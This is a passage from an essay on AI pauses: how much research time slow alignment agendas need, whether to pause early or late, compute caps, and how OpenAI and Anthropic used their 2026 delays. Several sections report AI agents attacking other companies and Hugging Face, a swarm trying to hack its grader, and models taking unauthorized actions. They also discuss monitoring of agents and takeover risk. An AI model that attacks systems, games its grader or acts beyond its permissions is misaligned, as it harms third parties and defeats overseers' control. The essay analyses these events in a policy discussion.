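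Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture ARC had been working on. ARC confirmed it in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. Its researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now call this work a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling the question. They consider the result only a small setback for the wider agenda and are moving effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

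AI's mathematical results in 2026 may considerably shorten theoretical agendas, but mainly the parts that someone has already stated as precise problems. Kosoy and Demski are still looking for many of the definitions they need, and models have so far been poor at judging philosophical arguments.

### Mathematically guaranteed AI

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is the best-known attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees. In this approach, an AI produces software or a control system along with evidence that it meets a formal safety specification. Researchers need a mathematical model of the part of the world the system will affect, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a way to prove that the system will stay safe or to bound the chance that it will not.

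How long it takes to obtain useful guarantees depends mostly on what the system is for, because a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Engineers already have good models of electrical circuits, so they might obtain useful guarantees for a power-grid controller within a few years. But a general-purpose assistant affects people's health, money and politics, and nobody knows how to write down an adequate model of all that or a complete definition of harm.

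Better AI mathematicians would speed up the proofs, but perhaps not the models or the specifications. By rough counts, between 10 and 100 people do this kind of research, more than work on most theories of agents. There is no reliable estimate of when it could cover an AI more capable than people.

### Genetic enhancement

Parents using IVF could choose among embryos by a genetic score that partly predicts intelligence. If the score explains 10% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the child's expected IQ by about five points. That figure assumes the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between unrelated people, which it may not.

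Five points would not transform alignment research. A larger gain would need several rounds of selection, in which scientists turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, use those to make new embryos, and select again. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but would have to develop a safe method for people. Several rounds might take only a few years, but the children born from the final embryos would still have to grow up before they could do research.

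If the technique takes v years to develop and people start doing useful research at age a, the total wait is

*R = v + 0.75 + a,*

where 0.75 years is the length of a pregnancy. A prodigy might contribute at 18, while someone who finishes a doctorate first might be 27. Even if the technique were ready today, the wait would be between about 19 and 28 years. Five years of development would make it 24 to 33. AI could shorten v, but it can do little about a.

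A cautious society would wait longer. If doctors followed a small first group to age ten before offering the technique widely, most of the enhanced researchers would start work about 30 years from now at the earliest. If transformative AI is four years away, it would have to be delayed by at least 26 years.

Kosoy thinks genetic enhancement "will take too long". She also objects that changes that raise intelligence could alter people's values in ways that are hard to detect, and she believes the necessary experiments are illegal in most countries. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but she expects this to be harder than solving the technical alignment problem.

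### Brain emulation

With emulated researchers, nobody would have to rely on an AI's judgment about questions that are hard to check. To make one, scientists would have to scan a brain in enough detail, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole.

In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. If the number of neurons scientists can map doubled every year, they would need about 19 years to reach a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strongly each connection responds.

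An AI safety researcher has made a much shorter guess, with "very low confidence", that emulation might take 3 to 5 years once fairly powerful AIs exist. The researcher assumes a huge amount of AI labour, a budget that might reach trillions of dollars and perhaps the use of government powers to speed things up. The researcher considers the project almost hopeless if a company has a lead of a year or less to use on it.

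The 3 to 5 years start when powerful AI arrives, so even a very long pause before then might not bring emulation much closer. Plan A would hold AI at about the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s to around 2040, which is just about long enough if the 3-to-5-year guess is right. The AIs would also have to be safe enough to help with the project, and ensuring that would take up some of the time.

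### Why estimates range from a year to decades

Estimates for alignment as a whole vary even more than those for the separate programmes. Amodei speaks of an extra year or two, while the AI Futures Project speaks of many years. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that even decades "might or might not be enough" to prepare.

These estimates are for different goals. Amodei's was for greatly reducing the chance that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Karnofsky wanted developers to stop until they could go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, then stop again before the risk rose. His estimate of decades also included time to build up information security, which he thought could take years.

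The time needed depends on how low the risk of catastrophe must be. In a simple model where the risk starts at 20% and research halves it every h years, reducing it to a target p takes *h × log₂(20% / p)* years.

| How fast research halves the risk | Down to 10% | Down to 1% | Down to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | 1 year | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| Every three years | 3 years | 13 years | 23 years |

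If each extra year of research halved the risk of catastrophe, two years would cut it from 20% to 5%. That would be a great reduction by most standards, but few people would call a 5% risk negligible. Two people who agree about the speed of research could therefore name one year and eight years, because one would accept a 10% risk and the other wants 0.1%.

Amodei also hopes for very small risks, so his disagreement with Lifland seems to be about the speed of research as well as the target. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", while Lifland is unimpressed by the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how quickly alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

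Karnofsky's estimate is three years old and should probably carry less weight than the recent ones, because models in 2023 were much less useful as research subjects and assistants. But he based his view partly on the need for scientific breakthroughs, and we still can't predict when those will happen.

The estimates may also be far apart because the time needed depends on whether existing alignment and control methods keep working. Christiano puts a 20–30% chance on them breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. Another year or two of careful work might be enough if they don't, but if they do, researchers will need a new approach and could easily need a decade or more. An average of the two cases would be misleading, because the time needed would probably be close to one or the other.

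Christiano doubts that the world would get a decade. In the bad case, he expects people to gain "months or years rather than decades", and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would also spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can in advance.

Few people have addressed the longer possibility directly. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs "10-30 years of serial research" that nobody can divide up, and whether Anthropic's culture is ready for pauses of more than ten years. The 10-30 year range is part of a question, not an estimate.

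### Which delays could rescue which programmes

Forecasts of how long research will take are very unreliable, especially for theory. An engineer can list the steps left in building a bridge, but a theorist often doesn't know the next one and may spend a year on a conjecture that turns out to be false. The people working on an agenda are also more likely to believe in it, so their estimates are probably too optimistic.

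The table therefore gives a judgment about what is plausible. It assumes that transformative AI is four years away at the present pace, that researchers can keep working throughout the delay, and that each programme can succeed at all.

| Delay | Time available | Could plausibly finish in time because of the delay | Probably still too late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks | About 4 years | Only a programme that is already almost finished | All the programmes that need a breakthrough or a new generation |
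| One year | 5 years | ARC's explanations, if finding them proves tractable; guarantees for narrow systems | Theories of agents, emulation, genetic enhancement |
| Ten years | 14 years | Theories of agents; broader guarantees; emulation, if people can safely use powerful AI during the delay | Genetic enhancement |
| Open-ended | 20 years or more | Genetic enhancement; theories that take several decades | Nothing, if the delay lasts long enough |

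## Is a year of delay worth more before or after powerful models exist?

Governments could impose a one-year delay now, or wait until AI can do much of the alignment research itself. Leaving overhang aside, either delay moves the deadline back by a year, but researchers might get far more done during the later one, depending on how much of their work AI can speed up.

Suppose AI can do a share q of a programme's work s times as fast as people can, and cannot speed up the rest. The whole programme then runs at

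*1 / (1 − q + q/s)*

times its old speed, so one late year is worth that many early ones. The table takes s to be ten.

| Share of the work that AI does ten times as fast | What a late year is worth |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 5.3 early years |
| 50% | 1.8 early years |
| 10% | 1.1 early years |
| None | 1 early year |

The tenfold figure is illustrative, but not far-fetched. One participant in an online discussion of AI research assistants thought a five- to tenfold speed-up was plausible for people who mostly work on well-defined problems, where the assistant rarely needs redirecting. The participant thought this might describe ARC's work, but guessed that it was less often true of MIRI's or John Wentworth's. Genetic enhancement is close to the bottom row because AI would not make children grow up faster.

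### The case for waiting

Stronger models are better objects of study, and this is the basis of Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, when researchers would have had almost no deception or cheating to observe. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* makes a similar point. Each advance gives researchers a new concrete example of how deception works in practice, and companies have their own reasons to fix it, since customers want true answers rather than impressive-sounding ones. (Mowshowitz also calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but as a case of political overreach.)

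Amodei's argument seems to me to support a delay now better than a delay later. If today's models are an almost endless source of insight, as he says, researchers could study them for years before needing better ones. He also worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. So by his account, models may be both worth studying and fairly safe to study for only a short time.

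Stronger models are also better research assistants. One AI safety researcher thinks AIs would do most of the safety research in a late pause, so choosing which model to use and how far to trust it would matter more than the length of the pause. He would prefer a one-year pause under a manager he trusts to a three-year pause under the average head of an AI company. He illustrates this with three hypothetical successive models, each faster and more dangerous than the last. The two right-hand columns apply his numbers to research that would take people 20 years, assuming that AI can speed up all of it.

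| Model in use | Speed of research | Risk of catastrophe per year | Time needed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 times | 0.2% | 2 years | 0.4% |
| Second | 20 times | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| Third | 40 times | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |

With these numbers, a government that could hold a pause for two years should use the weakest of the three models, which would carry less than a fifth of the risk of the strongest. The strongest is the right choice only if the pause has to end within a few months. Much of the case for waiting until models are very powerful therefore depends on the assumption that any pause will be short.

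Another participant in the same discussion, however, would rather have one year with AI close to superintelligence than a hundred years of alignment research with today's models. That preference makes sense only if the AI would speed up the research at least a hundredfold, including the parts that need human judgment, and if people could trust the results.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez pointed out that a later delay would also come when more researchers are working in the field. Agendas with only a handful of researchers, where each newcomer takes years to train, gain less from this.

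### Would a pause bring a research "winter"?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would lower the quality of alignment research by limiting the feedback researchers get. In her view, people almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they have to build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

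Belrose argued that the world had already tried something like a pause. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view, this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such period, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

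One critic replied that MIRI's failure is poor evidence for the alternative. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, its research was unlikely to succeed, and the newer methods may have no chance at all. The critic also doubted that training a chatbot to behave well counts as progress on alignment, since it might only teach the model to play a nicer character. Theorists had always expected capable AI to understand what people want, but worried about whether it would care.

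Nate Soares had already questioned whether researchers needed stronger models. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, which Rob Bensinger wrote from Soares's notes in 2022, reports that Soares wanted researchers to do experiments as well as theory. But he thought they already had enough systems to experiment on, because people understood so little about the existing ones.

The years before 2020 are also a poor comparison for a pause. Researchers in 2015 had no capable language model to test ideas on. A pause stops companies from building better models but doesn't take away the best existing one, so if a pause had begun in 2023, researchers would have had GPT-4 throughout.

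Events since then have partly tested Belrose's prediction. Amodei says that when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July 2026, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody could have discovered this behaviour by studying GPT-4, which couldn't carry out an attack like that. Belrose was right on this point, and a pause in 2023 would have left researchers guessing about how large groups of capable agents go wrong.

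But the same evidence counts against the optimism that went with her prediction. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. She also argued that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such plans do nothing to improve a model's score. An attack on the grader, however, could improve the score, so training might encourage it. The incident also resembles an old theoretical worry that an AI pursuing almost any goal will try to gain access and power that nobody gave it. Experiments have so far supported that part of the theory more than Belrose expected, though one incident doesn't prove it, and predicting a danger correctly is much easier than finding a way to prevent it.

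I therefore accept her prediction for research on deception, cheating and groups of agents, but reject it for the slow agendas. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work never depended on better models. Theoretical work risks leaving false ideas untested with or without a pause, because most of these theories are years away from an experiment on any model. A pause now would also harm experimental research much less than one in 2023 would have, because researchers could keep studying existing models that deceive and cheat.

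### A late pause may never come

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace argues that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and models keep improving in the meantime. By the time everyone is confident that the models are dangerous, it is very late to begin stopping.

A commenter on the essay listed the steps to an agreement: win over the public and policymakers, work out the details, negotiate, renegotiate when the first round fails, and then perhaps wait two years for the agreement to take effect. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in those two years alone.

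Another commenter thought the United States could act much faster after a frightening incident. The government could tell the big companies to stop and work out the details later, which might achieve 80% of what a proper pause would. The commenter cited the government's recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence. Others objected that those controls restricted who could use a model and left the company free to develop the next one. That objection seems fair, but the episode does suggest that a government can move quickly once it wants to.

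*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives several reasons why a later pause may be harder. Governments may not want one, because an AI that can do most people's jobs would be worth a fortune and the industry would lobby hard against stopping just as the profits arrived. An AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Enforcement would be harder too, since inspectors will struggle to find secret projects if one person in a garage can do what once took a team of PhDs. Dickens also doubts that a company planning to use its lead over competitors for a last-minute pause would judge the risk honestly, since stopping would certainly cost it money and continuing would only risk disaster.

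Dickens gives one reason why a late pause might be easier. If AI starts taking people's jobs, the public may dislike AI enough to overcome the commercial pressure against pausing.

The AI Futures Project would start slowing AI down aggressively at about the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, but they all want a moderate one now, so that people learn how to run one. They also warn that if the aggressive slowdown waits for a milestone, the government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached this one.

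Some people think society may get only one pause and should save it for when AI can help with the research, when a pause might be ten times as useful. Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and pausing once would show them otherwise and leave the means to pause again in place.

A commenter replied to Grace that governments learned a good deal about Covid lockdowns in 2020, but the public may be less willing to accept them next time. Another answered that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. A third worried that a pause while the risk was still low might let China catch up and give opponents an argument against ever pausing again. This commenter saw about a 50-50 chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

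The speed-up formula lets us compare these risks. If a late year is worth m early ones, a one-year pause now adds to total research unless it lowers the chance of a one-year late pause by more than 1/m. That threshold is 19 percentage points when AI can speed up 90% of the work, and 91 points when it can speed up only 10%. AI can't make children grow up faster, so the threshold there is 100 points, and an early pause can't leave genetic enhancement worse off even if it rules out a later pause of the same length. Researchers with a slow agenda should generally accept whichever pause is available.

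As a middle course, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", governments could set up the means of restraining AI now and use them if stronger evidence of danger appeared. This addresses Grace's worry about how long it takes to stop, but it gives slow research no extra time until governments use the restraints.

### Is serial time the right thing to maximise?

When Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft agreement, a critic who shared many of their worries complained that it blurred the claim that the world *might* need to halt AI for decades with the claim that it definitely would. The critic accepted only the first. If alignment turned out to be easier, how quickly researchers solved it could matter a great deal, and a ban on AI research would slow them down.

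The critic mainly objected that serial time "isn't the only input that matters". Research also needs computing power for experiments, money, talented people, and capable AIs as both assistants and subjects. The critic asked MIRI to say what it was trying to maximise, and in particular how much it valued an extra year of serial time compared with an extra year with smart AIs to experiment on.

One reply was that the agreement leaves room for most of this. A government team that needed more computing power for a safety experiment could ask the international body for it, and if independent experts agreed, the body could commission a data centre. Somebody would have to justify such work as an exception, which MIRI's supporters prefer to a general permission.

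Another reply was that the disagreement might not matter much in practice. A deal would take at least a year to reach, and reaching one within three years would count as very successful. By then, companies would probably already have built the most capable AI that anyone could safely use, so there would be little point in arguing over whether the agreement should let them go further. Researchers could do a lot with those models, but this participant did not believe that anyone could safely build AIs to do all alignment research at scale.

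The critic is right that a programme needs a certain amount of work, and that time is only one of the things that produce it. Three years of research at ten times the speed produce as much work as thirty years without AI. But if AI can speed up only a tenth of the work, those three years produce about 3.3 years' worth. The two sides are making different guesses about how much of the work AI can speed up, and MIRI's emphasis on serial time is reasonable if the most important research is the kind that AI can't speed up.

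The choice also depends on how long a halt would last. A supporter of Plan A reported that agreements of this kind often broke down in war games. Someone who expects the agreement to collapse after a few years will want fast research done early in the halt. The same supporter said they would be happy to wait for human enhancement or brain emulation if a long halt were possible.

### Where a compute cap puts the extra time

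The AI Futures Project found that limiting research to a constant percentage of a company's compute adds most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak, which the group calls "the opposite of what we want". It would prefer to slow down late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with both alignment and governance.

Suppose AI development has four stages left, which would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months because AI speeds up its own research. A rule that halves the speed of progress would double the length of every stage. It would add 22.5 months in total, with 12 in the first stage and only 1.5 in the last.

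A cap would still add more time to the first stage than to the last, even though it slows a company more once AI does most of its research. At the speeds calculated earlier for a 15% cap (52% of normal in the first stage and 23% in the last), the first stage would take 11 months longer and the last would take five months longer.

The cap adds most of its delay early, but a theorist on a slow agenda gains as much from a month in the first stage as from a month in the last. The early months also don't depend on a government keeping the policy in place while AI transforms the economy. A waiting period, which adds more of its delay late, suits people who want to use powerful AI for safety research. Someone who cared only about slow research would choose whichever rule produced the longer total delay. If the two were equal, the cap would be safer, because most of its benefit would arrive before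 anyone could repeal it.

### Saving the lead for the end

Two AI safety researchers have drafted a roadmap for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. They advise it to keep improving its models until the models could take over AI development and safety research if they were trustworthy. The company should then stop and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. It should save the rest so that the AIs have time to proceed carefully once they are in charge.

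As in the general case for waiting, a company that stops later gets more help from AI and can test models closer to the ones it is worried about. The researchers would add an earlier pause if the company had a large lead, though they think that unlikely. If models were about to become too powerful to control before the planned pause, the company could stop earlier, but the researchers think it is probably safer overall to accept some of that risk and save the time for the planned pause. They also see a case for slowing down early when security is poor and foreign competitors advance mainly by copying. The company would then lose almost none of its lead, because its competitors would slow down too.

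The researchers think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. They expect real companies to behave less sensibly, racing past the point where they should have stopped.

Even if everything went well, the pause would last less than a year. If AI did its share of the work ten times faster, a full year would be worth 5.3 years of ordinary work to a programme that AI could mostly do, which might be enough to finish something like ARC's search for explanations. A theory of agents that depended on human judgment for nine-tenths of its progress would gain about 13 months. If genetic enhancement takes five years to develop, it needs at least 24 years in total, and a full year's pause would provide one of them.

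People who want to save the lead for later could accept all of these figures without changing their plan, because they expect AIs to do the research that decides the outcome. Someone who would trust only humans, or smarter humans, with that research has little reason to prefer a later year of delay and good reason to fear that it will never come. The dispute over timing is therefore partly about which research matters. Agreement on that would not end it, because people would still have to guess whether a government would stop the industry just as AI became able to do most people's jobs.

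## Would the time be spent on slow research?

A delay helps anyone who is already working on a slow research agenda. If transformative AI arrives a year later, a theorist looking for a definition of agency has an extra year to find one, even if every AI company spends that year working on commercial products. But the delay could still help slow research much less than its length suggests.

Companies might keep improving their models under another name, so the deadline would move less than it seems to. They might use the time to earn revenue. Or they might spend it on near-term safety work, such as fixing faults in current models, and leave slow research with as few people as before.

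Some of these losses are worse than others. The slow programme from earlier needs between five and 25 years and has a 45% chance of finishing in time after a ten-year delay. If hidden capabilities work used up half the delay, that chance would fall to 20%. If near-term safety projects hired away a third of the programme's staff, it would fall to about 27%, assuming again that output rises with the number of researchers to the power 3/4. If companies spent the whole ten years serving customers, it would stay at 45%, because chips that serve customers aren't training better models and theorists have little use for them.

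### Who does alignment research now

Unless the incentives change, extra time will probably go to the kinds of research people already do. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Rough counts by programme from the same year give only wide ranges and include some people more than once. The totals are below.

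| Kind of research | Rough number of people |
| --- | --- |
| Studying what happens inside models | 380–930 |
| Training, testing and monitoring current kinds of model | 310–920 |
| Mathematical guarantees | 10–100 |
| Theory, including theories of agents and ARC's explanations | 14–73 |

The bottom two rows, which contain most of the slow agendas, make up about 3% of the total if all the low figures are right and 9% if all the high ones are. The true share could be smaller, because the second row leaves out much of the everyday alignment work at AI companies, which nobody has counted. It could also be a little larger, because the theory row has no figure for general work on agent foundations. The counts exclude human enhancement and brain emulation.

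Funding follows a similar pattern. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, most of them concerned with language models. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million over several years, a large sum for research on mathematical guarantees. Vanessa Kosoy's group, by contrast, spent about $400,000 in a year.

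The AI industry could easily afford to fund more slow alignment research. SiliconANGLE reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion, enough to run Kosoy's group for about 160,000 years. That month, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, partly so that alignment research could keep up.

The answer depends partly on what a company means by alignment research. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops ways to train its assistant, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest, and tests whether it stays that way in many different situations. The team's recent reports are investigations of things Claude did without permission. An engineer who moved to alignment at Anthropic would most likely do this kind of work, which is useful but wouldn't bring a theory of agents any closer.

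### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In that time the team was supposed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The plan was fast compared with slow research agendas, but no company had promised so much to research on systems that didn't exist yet.

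Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

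The promise would have lost most of its value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it applied only to the compute the company had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has now will be only about 2% of its total after two years and 0.7% after three.

OpenAI broke the pledge while it was racing to build better models. A real pause would free the chips now used to train such models, so a safety team would face less competition for chips, though it would still have to compete with demand from customers.

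### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their delays in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the time to isolate the systems on which models run code, restrict those systems' internet access and extend the automatic monitoring of models' actions and reasoning. Researchers also applied alignment training at more stages, for instance to make models more honest about what they had done and less inclined to exploit flaws in how they were graded.

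OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. The company had moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, so some of it could resume before other work. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

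The new monitoring may add more time than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of a company's research compute, software progress would be about 8% slower by Greenblatt's formula, a delay of two months over two years. The real figure is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the research. But the overhead is permanent, so the delay keeps growing, whereas a two-week pause adds at most two weeks.

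On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behaviour. About seven weeks later the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

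The public record of those seven weeks mostly concerns products and safeguards. The posts collected in OpenAI's *Safety* announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October, a cybersecurity model on 5 November and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads on 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards, from secure test environments to checks on released models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. None of this is slow research, and some of it is hard to tell apart from ordinary product development, since a model that stays within its instructions is both safer and easier to sell.

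Anthropic moved more people, shifting about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April (Fortune, 2026). Product teams also stopped developing new features, and pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents behind some of these changes on poor operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

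So a company can quickly redirect many skilled people, including some who would otherwise be building its next model. But Axios reports that each team could go back to its old work once it had met certain security criteria, so these people were not changing careers.

The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November has a similar purpose. The company postponed the training from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Better security may protect the company's lead by stopping a rival from stealing the model, but it isn't alignment research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models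 while its safety measures catch up.

These were sensible ways to spend a few weeks. A fifteen-year programme would have gained almost nothing from six weeks of extra staff, and the faults in existing models were urgent. The companies' choices are therefore weak evidence about what they would do with ten years. Those choices do suggest that a company uses a delay to fix whatever caused it.

### Capabilities work under another name

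It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has really stopped. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as Amodei notes, which makes an entirely fake pause less likely. But an evaluator with full access might still not know whether to count a project as safety or capabilities research.

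A longer pause would create more of these problems. In an online discussion of how a responsible company should prepare for one, a participant worried that capabilities researchers would continue their old work without technically training a frontier model, or leave for a start-up. The participant wanted companies to be able to move more than half their compute and capabilities researchers to safety. If a company tried to raise the share of its effort devoted to safety from 2% to 50% all at once, it would waste much of that effort in the confusion.

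Another participant argued that staff at the leading companies would be best placed to make progress on urgent alignment problems, because they have the most relevant skills and a head start in working with the best models. Someone replied that these companies would also have the strongest momentum towards building more powerful AI, deals that would make them rich if they did, and a culture built around scaling, so many other places would be better for safety research. Both points seem right, but the first matters mainly for research on the companies' own models, since few people at an AI company have an advantage in the theory of agents.

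*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, draws on an interview with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. The interview left its author, who had supported a pause, more doubtful. Antra considers the idea that scientists would use a pause to work out a safe transition a "pipe dream". A nuclear weapon is of little use as a threat unless other countries know about it, but someone who builds a more powerful AI can profit from it in secret. Small groups currently have little reason to look for better ways to train AI, because they expect the leading companies to find them first. A ban on those companies would change that, and some of the research would move to places where nobody was watching.

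For these reasons, antra doubts that any rules on training would hold for more than three or four years. In the earlier example, a delay of three and a half years gives the slow programme a 12.5% chance of finishing, which is low but still a benefit. The argument is also less convincing for small groups than for governments or companies, because a small group could find a better algorithm but lack the chips to make much use of it.

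But antra also says that politics would make a pause almost impossible to end. This is a serious objection for people who want the benefits of AI, but a pause that lasted would give slow researchers all the time they need, provided that secret projects didn't overtake them.

The author still favours shifting resources from capabilities to alignment, as long as people plan it well in advance. A third person in the conversation doubted that this would be enough, because "alignment" had become something of a buzzword and covered some goals they considered harmful. Such a loose term is also a problem for slow agendas, because a government could double its spending on alignment without any new theorists getting jobs.

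### MIRI's change of strategy

In June 2024, MIRI announced in its newsletter that it would stop supporting its own agent foundations team, even though it wants a halt that could last for decades and did more than anyone else to start the theory of agents. Companies might be expected to neglect slow research because they have products to sell, but MIRI doesn't have that reason.

In the discussion under the newsletter, a MIRI employee said the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, although the employee thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI now mainly aimed to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case this helped somebody come up with a better idea. It still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

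Since then MIRI has put most of its effort into communications and governance. Its leaders published a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligence in 2025, and its governance researchers wrote the draft agreement for an international halt.

A critic in the same discussion objected that delaying AI by a year achieves little if no useful alignment research happens in that year. The critic thought the goal should be to maximize the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. The earlier formula, *x = e(A + d)*, is nearly the same, but also counts the years before the delay. It gives a rough estimate of the delay needed to offset MIRI's decision. Suppose transformative AI is four years away and closing the team reduced the effort on theories of agents by a tenth. MIRI's campaigning would then have to delay AI by a little over five months to make up for it. The actual loss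 was probably smaller, since at least one former member of the team still works on the subject.

Five months is a lot for one small organisation to achieve, but it isn't absurd if MIRI has a real chance of helping to cause a halt that lasts for years. A 5% chance of a ten-year halt gives an expected halt of six months. The decision can therefore make sense even for somebody who cares only about slow research, but it doesn't show that MIRI has a research programme ready to fill the time.

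A researcher then at OpenAI raised a related worry about advocacy for a pause. The researcher argued that people do better research when they are fascinated by the problem, and that a movement organised around stopping AI might come to see technical work as hopeless, or even as a way for companies to look responsible. The researcher admitted to caricaturing the cultures of both research and advocacy. One reader replied that a campaign could also bring in allies and money, as environmentalism has done for clean energy.

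### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research over safety, with different results. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Researchers complied, although no law required them to.

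In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on provisional rules that ended the general moratorium. Safer experiments could go ahead with modest precautions, riskier ones needed stronger containment, and the most dangerous stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

During this period, some researchers worked on making the bacteria themselves safer. For some riskier experiments, the guidelines required a strain so weakened that at most one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. At the University of Alabama, Roy Curtiss and his colleagues disabled a common strain of *E. coli* one function at a time, until it needed chemicals that the human gut doesn't supply and died on contact with bile. The work took more than a year, longer than they had hoped, and NIH approved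 the strain in 1976. It was awkward to grow, but other laboratories soon used it to clone rat insulin genes. The dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the decade.

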